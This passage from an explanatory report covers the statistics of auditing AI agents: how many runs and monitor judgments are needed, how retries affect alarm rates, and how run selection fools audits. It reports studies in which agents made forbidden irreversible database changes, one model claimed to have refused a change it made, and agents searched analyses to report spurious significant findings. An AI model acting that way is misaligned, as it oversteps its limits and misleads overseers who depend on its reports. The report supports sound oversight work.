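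Mehta also asked three of the models how confident they were, and inconsistency still predicted errors better than their ratings did. On the same questions, inconsistency had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for the ratings. An auditor can repeat a run without access to the model's internals or knowledge of the correct answer.

Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed also helped three of the four models. Claude's accuracy rose from 81.5 to 87.8 per cent, but only 62 per cent of questions passed this filter. By implication, Claude was right on about 71 per cent of the rest, so most of the answers the filter removed were correct. Gemini's accuracy rose by only about one point, even though its action sequences had been the best predictor of failure in the study.

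Inconsistency and error are related partly because hard questions produce more of both. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants a warning, but inconsistency may add little if the auditor already knows which tasks are hard. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the relationship remained for three models but disappeared for Claude.

The warning also fails when an agent makes the same mistake every time. Of Claude's 33 failures, 20 came with at most two action sequences, compared with 11 of 44 for Llama 3.1 70B. Claude was the most accurate of the four models, but its errors were the hardest to catch by running the agent again. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern would be a problem for auditors if it held for more accurate agents generally. *GraphACM* (2026), which also measures the consistency of agents' actions, warns against using consistency alone to authorise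 consequential actions.

Some of these consistent failures were mistakes by the grader. Mehta found that, on the hardest questions, about 30 per cent of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct but written differently from the reference, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

### From failing agents to mistaken monitors

Mehta's results concern whether the agent failed, but an auditor may want to know whether the monitor's verdict is wrong. Flips are most informative about this when the monitor judges the same run again. In the running example, the monitor is wrong about 10 per cent of runs, and its errors on repeated judgments are independent. The table gives the share of verdicts that are wrong when two verdicts differ and when they match.

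| What the auditor repeats | Wrong when verdicts differ | Wrong when verdicts match |
|---|---|---|
| The judgment only | 50% | 1.2% |
| The agent's run, judged once each time | 12.6% | 7.9% |

When a monitor judges the same run twice, a changed verdict is a strong warning of error here, and matching verdicts are strong evidence that the monitor is right. A change in verdict between fresh runs barely affects the odds that a given verdict is wrong, because most such changes occur when the agent really did behave differently. Judging the same run again is therefore a better way for an auditor to find the monitor's mistakes than running the agent again.

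The reassurance depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the monitor always misjudges 5 per cent of runs and makes enough random errors on the others to keep the total at 10 per cent. Its same-output flip rate falls from 18 to 9.5 per cent, so it looks almost twice as steady, but the share of matching verdicts that are wrong rises from 1.2 to 5.8 per cent. If every error were repeated on every check, as should happen with the scripts that Dong and colleagues audited, no verdict would flip and matching verdicts would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, the same rate as single verdicts.

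## What one audited run can show about an agent

Even a correct verdict on one run is weak evidence about an agent that misbehaves only occasionally. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 5 per cent of its runs on a task, and the monitor flags 80 per cent of those runs. An audit of one run then has a 4 per cent chance of catching misconduct (0.05 × 0.8). A monitor that never missed misconduct would raise that chance only to 5 per cent, because the other 95 per cent of runs contain none.

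### Catching rare misconduct

If runs are independent and each audit has a 96 per cent chance of missing the misconduct, the chance that n audits all miss it is 0.96ⁿ, which first drops below 5 per cent at 74 runs. An auditor who gets no flags in 74 runs can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the flag rate is below 4 per cent. After one clean run, the auditor can say with the same confidence only that the rate is below 95 per cent.

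If the monitor also raises false alarms on 2 per cent of proper runs, an agent that never misbehaves would have about a 78 per cent chance of getting at least one flag over 74 runs, compared with 99 per cent for the misbehaving agent. An auditor who failed every agent with a flag would therefore also fail most agents that never misbehave.

Counting the flags separates the two agents better but takes more runs. In 74 runs, the misbehaving agent gets 4.4 flags on average and the innocent one 1.5, so their counts often overlap. If ten or more flags in 260 runs counted as failure, the misbehaving agent would fail about 95 per cent of the time and the innocent one about 4 per cent. Having a person read the flagged runs is probably cheaper. For an innocent agent, that means reading one or two of the 74 runs, and no further runs are necessary if the reader is reliable.

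### A test on agents that damage databases

In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) measured how often a single audit would miss damage that an agent sometimes causes. The agents worked with simulated customer-service and IT systems on 20 tasks. In one, the agent should stop until an advisory board has approved a change. Every run began with a fresh database. Afterwards, a program compared the database with its starting state and counted the run as damaging if the agent had made an irreversible change outside the scope of its task. No language model judged the runs, so any variation in the results comes from re-running the agent, not from a monitor.

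The study covers nine models from six families and 2,128 runs. Under the main protocol, each model attempted every task 8 or 16 times, and three models attempted the approval task 32 times. At least one model from every family caused damage on the approval task, at rates ranging from 1 run in 16 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 12 in 16 for Llama 3.3 70B. But no model caused damage in every run of any task.

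Khurdi used four models while developing the test, and 13 pairs of model and task from this group had at least one damaging run. Auditing a single run of such a pair would have missed the damage 80 per cent of the time on average. The average miss rate was 57.5 per cent for the five such pairs from three models held back until the test was final. Khurdi treats this second figure as descriptive only, because the study plan required at least eight pairs.

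Both averages are probably too low, because they include a pair only if damage appeared in its runs. If an agent causes damage in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 66 per cent chance that eight runs will contain none and the pair will be left out. When damage does appear, the observed rate will average 15 per cent, three times the true rate. Khurdi's data include a likely example. One model caused damage in 3 of 8 pilot runs of the approval task, but in only 1 of 16 runs in a longer test.

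Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine models, caused damage in 5 of its 32 runs on the approval task and in none of its runs on the other 19 tasks. At that rate, an auditor who checks one run of the approval task has an 84 per cent chance of seeing no damage, and would need about 18 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing any. With only 32 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 33 per cent, so the auditor might need as few as 8 runs or as many as about 55.

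Khurdi concludes that task audits before deployment cannot certify an agent that acts on real systems. The data support this for audits of one run per task. But an auditor who ran the approval task 18 times would probably catch Opus, so the results are a better reason to repeat audits than to abandon them. Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage at intermediate rates, so the study doesn't measure how common such damage is in ordinary work.

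An auditor with an imperfect monitor would need even more runs. The test environment's built-in checks covered only the parts of the database relevant to the task's goal, and they passed 21 of 58 damaging runs on the approval task. If they caught Opus's damage at the same rate, an auditor relying on them would need about 29 runs instead of 18. The agent's own account can be even less reliable. In 12 of its 16 runs, Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change but reported that it had refused, so a monitor relying on that report would have cleared all 12.

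### How retries change the error rates

Software often retries a task, and a reviewer may have to respond if any attempt raises an alarm, so a monitor's false-alarm rate per run does not determine its rate per task. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates the rate per task for a monitor that flags 5 per cent of safe attempts. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22.6 per cent over five safe attempts and 40.1 per cent over ten. If the errors always fall on the same tasks, the rate stays at 5 per cent however many attempts there are. If no two errors ever fall on the same task, it reaches 50 per cent with ten attempts.

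Retries also give the agent more chances to misbehave. An agent that misbehaves in 5 per cent of its runs has a 40 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once in ten independent runs.

Gao tested several monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to make the agent carry out an attacker's task. The agent made up to ten attempts at each case, and each monitor scored every attempt once, after the agent had read the planted text but before it acted. Most of the monitors were probes, small classifiers that use a model's internal activations, but the table shows one that used only the visible record, as the monitors in most post-hoc audits do. Gao set a new alarm threshold for each number of attempts, so that safe attempts should raise an alarm in at most 5 or 10 per cent of cases.

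| Attempts per case | Cases with an unsafe attempt | Share of these caught, 5% limit | Share of these caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 of 48 | 36% | 64% |
| 3 | 31 of 77 | 19% | 74% |
| 5 | 33 of 81 | 9% | 67% |
| 10 | 38 of 82 | 5% | 58% |

With more attempts, the threshold must exceed the highest score among more safe attempts, so it tends to rise, and fewer unsafe attempts exceed it. Under the 5 per cent false-alarm limit, the monitor went from catching 5 of 14 cases to 2 of 38. Under the 10 per cent limit, the share caught did not fall steadily, but with ten attempts the monitor raised false alarms in 20 per cent of cases, above the limit. The numbers are small and Gao labels the comparison post hoc, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size.

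To set a threshold with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor's false-alarm rate is at most 5 per cent, an auditor also needs at least 59 innocent cases, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5 per cent. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at one case count as one. Another of Gao's tests, on customer-relations software, had only 23 innocent cases. The procedure could not certify any threshold and raised no alarms, but Gao does not count this as a false-alarm rate of zero.

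### Choosing a run after seeing the results

In the 70/30 example, the monitor flags 34 per cent of the agent's runs. If a developer runs the agent three times and submits a cleared run whenever there is one, only about 4 per cent of submissions will be flagged (0.34³). A critic who runs the same agent three times looking for a flagged run will find at least one 71 per cent of the time.

If the developer keeps running the agent until the monitor clears a run, and submits only that run, every submission will pass. If the monitor detects 90 per cent of misbehaving runs, even an agent that misbehaves every time will pass within ten attempts on average. An auditor can allow for this if they know the number of attempts, but not if they see only the submitted run.

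Developers can also choose how to score. In a simulation by Messing, a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the best gains 0.26 points on a five-point scale without any real improvement. Averaging over five prompts and three judge models cuts this gain by 46 per cent, but averaging over eight prompts with a single judge cuts it by only 12 per cent, because most of the exploitable variation is between judges.

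An agent can make a similar choice within a single run by trying several analyses and reporting the most impressive. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave agents simulated data from an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome, and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. An analysis chosen in advance would produce a p-value of 0.05 or less in about 5 per cent of such datasets. GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value that low for 97 of 99 datasets, and the other agents tested did so at least 54 per cent of the time.

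Their correction relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a human analyst, can start again with no memory of the data:

1. The investigator saves the code of the reported analysis and runs it on many random subsamples of the data.
2. A program sorts the subsamples into favourable ones, where the p-value is no higher than the reported one, and unfavourable ones.
3. The agent starts afresh on subsamples from each group, with the original prompt, and the investigator records how often it picks the same analysis.

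Let u be the reported p-value, and let a₁ and a₀ be the shares of favourable and unfavourable subsamples on which the agent picks that analysis again. Then

corrected p-value = u·a₁ / (u·a₁ + (1 − u)·a₀)

In one example using real survey data, GPT-6-Luna reported that people in countries with more immigrants were less supportive of government help for the unemployed, with a p-value of 0.0123. It picked this analysis again on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavourable ones, which raises the p-value to 0.030. The p-value would have stayed the same if the agent had picked the analysis equally often in both groups. The agent described its search in the log as a "breadth check", but it also wrote that it chose this outcome because it had the clearest negative estimate.

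On the simulated data without effects, the correction lowered the share of significant results from 98 to 5.1 per cent. Each analysis required 640 replays, and in 19 of the 99 cases the original analysis did not recur in any of them. Gunsilius and colleagues count those cases as not significant, which helps to keep the rate low. The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test (with 240 replays) detected an effect 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for a test of employment chosen in advance.

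The method corrects only for the agent's own choices under a fixed prompt. If a person runs the agent five times and reports the best result, the replays don't include that selection and so can't correct for it. An investigator could presumably replay a written rule, such as "report the lowest p-value of five", along with the agent. For most audits, keeping a record of every run is simpler.

### Dividing a budget between runs and judgments

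An auditor who wants to estimate the flag rate on one task can pay for more runs or for more judgments of each run. Suppose the agent makes r runs and the monitor judges each of them m times. For a run with flag probability q, the share of flags among its m judgments has variance q(1 − q)/m. The runs also differ in q, which adds Var(q). Averaging over r independent runs divides the total by r:

variance of the estimated flag rate = [Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)]/m] / r

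More judgments per run reduce only the second term, while more runs reduce both. In the 70/30 example, Var(q) is 0.134 and E[q(1 − q)] is 0.09. Ten judgments of one run give a standard error of 0.38, which makes the estimate almost useless, and unlimited judgments of that run would lower it only to 0.37. One judgment of each of ten runs gives 0.15.

One judgment per run is not always the best choice, though, because a run can cost much more than a judgment. If c is the cost of a run divided by the cost of a judgment, the total cost is proportional to r(c + m). For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

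m = √(c × E[q(1 − q)] / Var(q))

If a run costs 20 times as much as a judgment, this gives √(20 × 0.09/0.134), or about 3.7. The table shows what the auditor can buy with a budget equal to the cost of 240 judgments.

| Judgments per run | Runs the budget allows | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.134 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.260 |

Small departures from the best number make little difference, but the last row shows how much an auditor can lose by judging the same few runs repeatedly.

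An auditor can estimate the best m from a small pilot, because E[q(1 − q)] is half the same-output flip rate and Var(q) is half the difference between the two flip rates. The best m would be two or three with the same costs and the ratios that Bogavelli and colleagues found in their voice agents' scores for following instructions and policies.

In the example, the flag rate is 34 per cent and the rate of misconduct is 30 per cent, and more runs or judgments would not remove the difference. An auditor who knows the monitor's error rates can calculate the rate of misconduct by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flag rate, then dividing by the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate: (0.34 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.30. The division also increases the standard error, from 0.15 to 0.19 for ten runs with one judgment each.

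### Spreading the runs over many tasks

Most audits cover many tasks, and the flag rate differs between them. With n tasks, r runs of each task and m monitor verdicts per run, the variance of the overall estimate is the sum of the variance between tasks divided by n, the variance between runs divided by nr, and the monitor noise divided by nrm. If the total number of runs, nr, is fixed, only the first term depends on how the auditor distributes the runs. It is smallest with as many tasks as possible and one run of each.

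In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues give an example with 400 runs in which differences between tasks contribute five times as much variance as differences between repeated runs of the same task. Dividing the 400 runs among 100 tasks, with four runs each, gives a standard error 68 per cent lower than dividing them among ten tasks, with 40 runs each.

This advice applies to an auditor who wants an average over tasks of a certain kind, but it can mislead one looking for rare damage on a particular task. One run of each of Khurdi's 20 tasks would have caught damage by Opus only about 16 per cent of the time, because all of it was on the approval task. With one run per task, an auditor also can't tell differences between tasks from differences between runs.

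Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for educational and psychological tests, extends this reasoning to any number of sources. It estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of the scores and then projects how reliable a planned design would be. Reliability here is the share of the variance that comes from what the evaluator wants to measure. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, apply the theory to 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks. To rank models independently of the scaffold, they use

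reliability = M / (M + T/n + S/s + R/(ns))

where M is the variance between models, T reflects how models' relative performance changes from task to task, S reflects how it changes from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining variance. The design has n tasks and s scaffolds. If M and S are equal and there are two scaffolds, reliability cannot exceed 0.67 however many tasks the evaluator adds, because S/s does not shrink.

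Hardy and colleagues found this limit in real benchmarks. With the scaffolds that the evaluations used, even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one would have raised it from 0.44 to 0.75. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of models alone. An auditor can therefore say much more about the agent that ran than about the same model in other software.

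These figures measure task success, not monitors' verdicts. The data also contain few repeated runs with the same model, scaffold and task, so the analysis cannot separate variation between runs from the rest of R.

An audit that ranks agents with a single monitor probably has a similar limit, since extra tasks and runs would not remove that monitor's bias for or against particular agents. Messing's projections for judging fixed responses are consistent with this. Using three judge models and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 per cent at nine times the cost. Increasing to five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 3 per cent, at 120 times the original cost.

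### How many runs each task needs

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use. Another model judged each answer against a reference answer, apparently once, so the figures reflect variation between the agent's runs plus some noise from the monitor. They then calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from differences between questions. A value of 1 means each question gets the same verdict in every run, and a value near 0 means nearly all of the variation is between runs of the same question.

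The estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs per question on the two easier levels of GAIA and after about 32 on the hardest. With fewer runs, they were too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs to 0.30 with 64.

Much of this drift comes from the formula, which includes some run-to-run variation in its estimate of the variance between questions. Subtracting that variation would remove most of the drift, although estimates from few runs would still be noisy. The recommended numbers therefore serve better as a guide for this formula than as a minimum for every audit.

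The intraclass correlation also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty, so it does not measure how often verdicts change. Doubling the variance within questions can convert the published figures into the rate at which verdicts change when the agent is run again.

| GAIA level | Agent | Correct answers | Intraclass correlation | Fresh-run flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 23% | 0.56 | 16% |
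| 1 (easiest) | GPT-5 | 62% | 0.77 | 11% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 7% | 0.30 | 9% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-5 | 44% | 0.63 | 19% |

On level 3, GPT-5's verdicts changed about twice as often as GPT-4o's. Mustahsan and colleagues nevertheless conclude from GPT-4o's low correlation that its single-run results there are essentially unreliable, and that GPT-5 is more consistent. The correlation is low because GPT-4o failed almost every question, which left little difference between questions to measure.

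Two runs per task are enough to estimate the average fresh-run flip rate. If the true rate is 25 per cent, two runs on each of 200 tasks estimate it with a standard error of about three percentage points. An auditor needs more runs per task to make claims about individual tasks, such as whether the agent ever causes damage on one of them.

### What an audit report should state

A reader can judge how far a verdict extends beyond the audited run only if the report includes the following figures:

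- **The numbers of tasks, runs and judgments.** These should include runs that crashed or that the auditor discarded. On one of Khurdi's tasks, 9 of a model's 16 runs ended in errors, but all nine had already damaged the database. Leaving them out would have lowered the damage count from 10 of 16 to 1 of 7.
- **The number of flags, with an interval.** No flags in 20 runs of a task is still compatible with a flag rate of up to 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
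- **Both flip rates.** The report should give the same-output rate and the fresh-run rate separately, with the number of pairs behind each.
- **The monitor's detection and false-alarm rates.** The reader also needs to know how many known cases these rates come from and whether they apply to a single run or to a set of retries.
- **The rule for choosing runs.** If the report presents one run out of several, it should say how many there were and how the auditor or developer picked it.
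- **The set-up.** This means the versions of the agent's model and of the monitor, their prompts and settings, the agent's tools, and the threshold for a flag.

For the agent at the start of this section, such a report might state that the auditor made 74 independent runs of one task, discarded none and got no flags. The flag rate would then be below 4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the monitor is known to catch 80 per cent of misconduct, the agent's rate of misconduct on that task would be below 5 per cent at the same confidence.
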